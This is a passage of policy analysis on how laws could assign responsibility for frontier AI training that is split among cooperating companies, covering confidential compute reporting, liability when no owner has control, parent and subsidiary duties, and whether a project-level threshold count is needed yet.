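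Sharing compute figures also raises a competition problem, because if Alder and Cedar are rivals, the figures could reveal how large their next models will be. Companies that already share weights have presumably accepted some of this risk, but a contributor that supplies only data may not have. It could report its operation count to the regulator, which would tell the coordinator only whether the total had passed 10^26.

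A company can also have no controlling owner under the control test, for example if three owners each hold a third of the company that directs the training and any two can decide. The company should then be responsible, since it can at least test the model and refuse to release it. But if its only money comes from its owners, it may be unable to pay for safeguards or fines. A law could require the owners to guarantee those costs, though an owner that had voted against the training run would reasonably object to paying.

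Making parents responsible also has a drawback. Alder might leave all research decisions to Birch, and Alder's managers might know very little about AI. If the law required those managers to approve every safety test, they could slow the work down without improving it. It would be better to make Birch do the testing and require Alder to ensure that Birch has the staff, money and authority it needs. Banks already have separate duties at company and group level, which is a reasonable precedent.

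Finally, a project count may not be worth its complexity yet. The largest known training run, Grok 4, came from a single developer, xAI, which any of these counts would cover. A project count would add work for companies that collaborate for ordinary reasons, and there is little evidence so far that groups split training runs to avoid a threshold. Lawmakers could first require developers to disclose who else contributed to a model and how much, which would show whether divided training is common enough to need the full rule.
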